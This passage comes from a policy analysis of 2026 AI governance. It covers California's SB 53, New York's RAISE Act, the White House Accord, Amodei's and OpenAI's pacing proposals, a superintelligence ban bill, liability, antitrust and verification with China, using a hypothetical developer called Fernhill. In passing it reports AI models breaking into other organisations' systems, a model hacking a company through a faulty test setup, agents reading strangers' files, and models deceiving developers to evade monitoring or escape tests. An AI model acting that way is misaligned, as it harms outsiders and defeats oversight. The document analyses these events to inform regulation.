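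Embedded evaluators from METR are more independent than those representatives were, because Boeing paid the representatives' salaries and decided their promotions. The representatives were more like an AI company's own safety staff, whose test results fill most of the documents that governments and customers read. The Boeing case is a strong reason not to rely on those results alone, but it doesn't show that companies should keep their employees out of testing, since nobody else knows the product as well. Congress kept the delegation system after the crashes but gave the FAA a say over which individuals could serve.

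MCAS is also a warning about the promise to finish tests first. Approval of an early version is weak evidence that a later one is safe, which is why the fingerprint of the tested version matters.

### What state laws require

Two American states have passed laws that make developers disclose how they handle the most serious risks. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law that December, and legislators later amended it to resemble California's law more closely. The table compares both laws with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

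| Measure | Main duties fall on | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above similar thresholds | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
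| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 | None | None |

SB 53 can give a voluntary promise legal force. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If Fernhill included its promise to finish the tests in that framework and then released the model without finishing them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Fernhill could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could also keep its stricter promises in a separate document. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and fears that a company can write one document for the law and actually use another.

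The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost Fernhill $1.8 billion in lost sales, which equals 1,800 maximum fines under SB 53. A fine would still establish publicly that a company had broken its promise, which could hurt it more than losing the money.

### Incidents that need not be reported

In August, Fortune (2026) argued that the public learned of the summer's break-ins only because companies chose to disclose them. SB 53 was already in force, but it defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face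 attack fits this second category. An agent's use of an exposed password to read strangers' files would probably fit neither.

The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely searches its records will rarely have to report. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an annual summary from 2027 without naming the companies. The summaries could improve national statistics, but Fernhill's rivals couldn't use them to check whether Fernhill had kept its promise.

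SB 53 comes closest to checking internal use. Large developers have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally and send the summaries to the same office, normally every three months. A summary could arrive long after a 14-day wait had ended, and it doesn't have to include logs.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a broken promise before any evaluator does. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever uses it informed about the company's response.

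The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not mention outside evaluators. That gap matters because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator learns much less if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly.

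METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A law could go further by protecting staff who report concerns to an approved evaluator. An engineer could then report a skipped test to an evaluator working on site, who could check the report.

### Audits without agreed terms

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit, but other bills have proposed outside checks. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and originally offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct.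 Illinois legislators considered outside audits of frontier developers in SB 315.

The White House Accord, a single page that Trump described as "morally binding", calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator as one of its four measures. It doesn't specify how auditors should work, and OpenAI can plausibly claim that its four limited agreements satisfy this measure. A company could also satisfy it by hiring a consultant for two weeks and letting its own lawyers edit the report.

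California's law, New York's law and the Accord also do not require a developer to tell anyone before it starts a training run, to account for its computing power, or to host an embedded evaluator. Fernhill could comply with all three and still break its promise not to train, and its rivals might find out only when the new model went on sale.

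## Laws and agreements to slow development

California and New York make developers disclose how they handle the worst risks, but don't limit what they train or how fast. To slow the whole industry, a law or agreement has to bind every frontier developer at once. Judging by the models of competition, it could help by making it less rewarding to be first, making a disaster worse for the developer, or letting rivals see what the others are doing.

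### Power to block a model

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then block the model's release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic wanted a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

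In November, Amodei went further, with five principles for a federal law:

- Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models and can block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
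- The government moderates how fast capability rises across the industry.

Officials could now block training and internal use as well as sale. This matters because a model can help build its successor, or escape from a test, before any customer uses it. Amodei's condition is that officials follow a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

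For the last principle, Amodei considers two methods, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The law could cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or, as he prefers, it could block models above a certain level of capability until their developers meet matching safety requirements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. The agency could block a model even if it posed no imminent danger.

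A developer blocked at a threshold until its safeguards were ready would gain little by getting there before its rivals, so it would have a reason to work on the safeguards first. A cap on computing power is easier to enforce than a capability threshold because inspectors can count chips, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A capability threshold avoids that problem but depends on good tests. Since a model cannot be tested before it is trained, officials would have to predict its capabilities from earlier models to decide whether to block a training run.

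According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They argue that companies could carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any system that approves a model whenever testers find nothing wrong. It has less force if developers have to show that their safeguards work, because a lack of evidence then counts against release.

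The European Commission already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

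For Fernhill, with sales of $52 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.56 billion, almost as much as the $1.8 billion the company would lose by delaying a model for six weeks. That is a deterrent, unlike California's $1 million fine. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the European market. If Fernhill trained a model, used it to build the next one and never sold it in Europe, the Commission would have little power to intervene.

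The United States has no comparable power. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### A compulsory wait before a model builds the next

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* says the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei proposes a legally required version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

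Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that these waiting periods were "too fast" and that the industry could still speed up dramatically. A simple example supports him. Suppose Fernhill needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Also suppose that Fernhill always uses its best permitted model and that computing power never limits its progress.

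| New model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Second | Day 270 | Day 315 |
| Third | Day 315 | Day 405 |
| Fourth | Day 338 | Day 450 |

The wait delays the fourth model by almost four months, which is useful for studying the earlier ones. But the interval between models still shrinks from 180 days to 45. A fixed wait therefore postpones the acceleration without preventing it. To keep the pace steady, the agency would have to keep lengthening the wait or block some models altogether. Real research will probably speed up less, because experiments take time and chips are scarce.

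The wait also reduces the reward for being first, since a developer can't immediately use a better model to extend its lead. The wait works only if someone inside the company can see what the model is doing, so it depends on the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants to require.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman's proposal, published a few hours after Amodei's, would limit how far AI can surpass people. OpenAI wants the limit to rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This contradicts the usual view, which Uuk and colleagues share, that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. The disagreement is about whether alignment is enough to keep a system under control when people can no longer follow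 or check what it does.

In practice, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require. Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so OpenAI's own models might have difficulty passing the test it proposes.

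The choice of measure is less convincing. OpenAI would use perplexity, its measure of text prediction, together with other evaluations. Perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a threshold based mainly on it could have missed almost all of the progress in those years. A developer could also stay below the threshold by improving its model through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code.

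Publishing this information still shows rivals something of OpenAI's pace. OpenAI chose to publish it despite its commercial sensitivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The article also quotes Altman calling the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The largest missing detail is enforcement. UA.News points out that OpenAI explains neither what governments would do nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, the proposal is voluntary for other developers, and a company that declined it would keep any advantage from going faster.

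### A ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the strictest measure before Congress. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules and begun reviewing models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders' office justified the bill by citing OpenAI and Anthropic models that had broken into other organisations' systems, and a Meta model that hacked another company after a faulty test setup gave it internet access.

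A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning it would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would apply to a developer before any disaster, which solves the problem that a court can collect nothing after one. They would also remove the commercial reward for building the product first, because nobody could legally sell it.

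Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* needs a better definition of superintelligence. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that models already on sale fit this description. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a considerably higher threshold by describing a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, but a developer would need to know in advance which of its models had that ability.

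Several employees of AI companies support the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

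Sanders and Casar think slowing development is not enough. Sanders argued that the driver of a car racing towards a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay for this last belief. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei's only objection were China, he should say yes. A refusal would mean that the disagreement is about whether safe development is possible, which no treaty would resolve.

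### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability slows a developer only if caution costs less than the damages it expects to pay. In the earlier example, Fernhill's six-week delay paid off for shareholders only if it cut the chance of an accident by at least 1.8 percentage points. The threshold was 0.3 points when everyone's losses counted. Courts could lower the shareholders' threshold to 0.3 points by making Fernhill pay for all $600 billion of damage. But if Fernhill has only $300 billion to lose, it can't pay more than that, and the shareholders' threshold is 0.6 points.

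Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He also says that obeying a new AI law should not protect them from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. thezvi agrees with both points. But nobody has established what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and a court that looks to common practice could excuse a careless company if its rivals were no more careful.

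The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a stricter system. When an AI accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, the developer would pay for the harm it did, plus punitive damages for the risk it took. Developers would also have to carry insurance, so they would pay for some of the danger in advance through premiums, and victims would have an insurer to collect from if the company failed.

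Insurers improve safety only if they can tell careful customers from careless ones, charge the careless ones more, and stand to lose their own money if they misjudge. Customers must also be unable to go without cover or find a less demanding insurer. Cyber insurance long failed to meet several of these conditions, because insurers competed for business and often asked customers for little more than a completed questionnaire. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections such as two-step logins.

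American nuclear power comes closer to meeting the conditions. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer charges less for plants with good ratings. A similar pool for AI would increase each developer's losses from an accident and let developers see their rivals' safety practices. But nuclear operators seldom compete to build the most powerful reactor, so they have less reason than AI companies to hide their work from each other.

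Insurance would also have a limited effect. Suppose Fernhill bought $10 billion of cover, and better safeguards cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5%. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the yearly premium would fall from $100 million to $50 million. That saving would pay for better monitoring but not for a delay that costs $1.8 billion. Insurers also lack the long record of accidents for AI that they use to set prices for other risks, and the same fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. In 2025, some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to carry insurance.

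### Joint slowdowns and competition law

Companies could agree to slow down without a law requiring it, but the agreement might be illegal. American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new products looks very much like one. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit alleging that they had conspired to delay developing pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

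Both cases show why an antitrust exemption should be narrow. The carmakers held back technology that the public wanted, whereas a pact between AI companies would be meant to hold back something dangerous. But the companies might use the same meetings to fix prices or delay harmless products. An exemption could cover only agreements about training and internal use of the most capable models, require a government official at the meetings, and expire on a set date.

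Congress could pass a law exempting agreements to slow AI development from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but private parties could still sue. Companies that join a voluntary agreement approved under the Defense Production Act gain a defence against antitrust claims.

Altman thinks companies need not wait for an exemption, and he is right about much of what they could do. A company that decides alone to pause, as OpenAI did in August and September, is not part of a conspiracy. Companies can also share safety research and jointly ask Congress for a law. They face a greater legal risk if they promise each other specific release dates or limits on training, but those promises would reassure a developer that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do. An exemption would help with such promises, but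 it would only allow companies to slow down, so a developer that preferred to race could still refuse to join.

### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to turn regulation to its own benefit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has also objected to rules that protect the largest firms. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls slowing the frontier a phrase that "functions like a moat". According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it.

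The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens over years and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. Amodei says the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies. But public debate offers limited protection against capture, because lobbyists can influence technical details that few voters will read.

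One of these details is the threshold at which the law applies. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that it classed models trained with 10^25 operations as frontier models, when the real frontier is at about 10^27. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller run, so the criticism is reasonable. The European Union also uses 10^25, while California and New York use 10^26.

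Rules can favour big companies mainly because of fixed costs. If embedded evaluators and the staff who deal with them cost $20 million a year, Fernhill would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 20%. Exempting companies below a revenue limit, as California does for its main duties, removes most of this burden, though a challenger would still face it once its revenue reached the limit.

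Slowing development could help the leader's rivals. If the government blocks models above a fixed level of capability, the leading company reaches that level first and has to stop while the others catch up. The effect of a compulsory wait depends on what "significantly more capable" means. If officials compare a new model with the best in the industry, only the leader has to wait. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, every company waits and their order is more likely to stay the same. Critics who suspect Anthropic of protecting its position could look at which comparison it supports.

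### Agreement with China

The most widely signed request from inside the industry is *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that the world has the option when it needs it. The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. It now has 1,386 signatories, up from 1,134 in late July. They include Amodei and Pachocki, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

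The signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so each needs assurance that the others will slow down too. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said the idea works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown voluntarily, before the government got involved.

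After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't limit what either country trains, and it would alert governments only to incidents that someone had noticed and chosen to report.

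The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would win. Amodei answers that America can slow down safely if it stops shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, blocks China's remote access to data centres, protects its models from theft, and cracks down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

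Hot Air disputes the US lead over China, reporting that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index can't show how close China is to automating AI research, but the result makes it risky to assume that lead is comfortable. In September, 33 researchers at Chinese companies and institutions also published a road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors.

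China's AI safety framework also warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. But when Amodei called for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The export controls Amodei supports make agreement harder in one respect, because China would have to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind. They could also give China a reason to negotiate, if the United States offered to relax them in return for limits it could verify.

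The hardest part is verifying compliance. For example, both countries might ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, or under ten months on 10,000 chips. The 10,000 chips might draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres do. Satellites could find the largest sites, but inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they were computing. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that Amodei supports, would require a way to confirm the location of exported chips, but it would not cover chips that China makes itself.

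The limit on training compute would also have to keep falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in two years a run of 10^26 operations will produce a model that would take 9 × 10^26 operations today. Negotiators could agree on a schedule of reductions, but they would need evidence about secret algorithms to set it correctly.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. They couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. Underground testing continued. A first AI agreement might likewise cover only what each side can already observe, such as the construction of very large data centres. That would make rivals' plans more visible, but it wouldn't stop secret research on smaller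 clusters.

### What Congress might pass

Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass lapses at the changeover, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce their ban again. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects vetoes and thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she believes Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. A bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills, which lends her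 view some support.

A narrow bill on testing and incident reports seems more likely to survive than a ban or a power to block training. Its supporters might have to accept pre-emption in return, meaning that federal law would override the states' own rules. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum rules that states can add to. The draft that leaked in October would have overridden some state laws, and UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists later promised to revise it.

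Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, finds the gap between Amodei's essays and Anthropic's lobbying hard to forgive. He says the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and that it would have barred the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Anthropic did support state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those mainly require disclosure. Amodei has promised to make his five principles a top priority. Bullock proposes to test that promise by writing the strong federal bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
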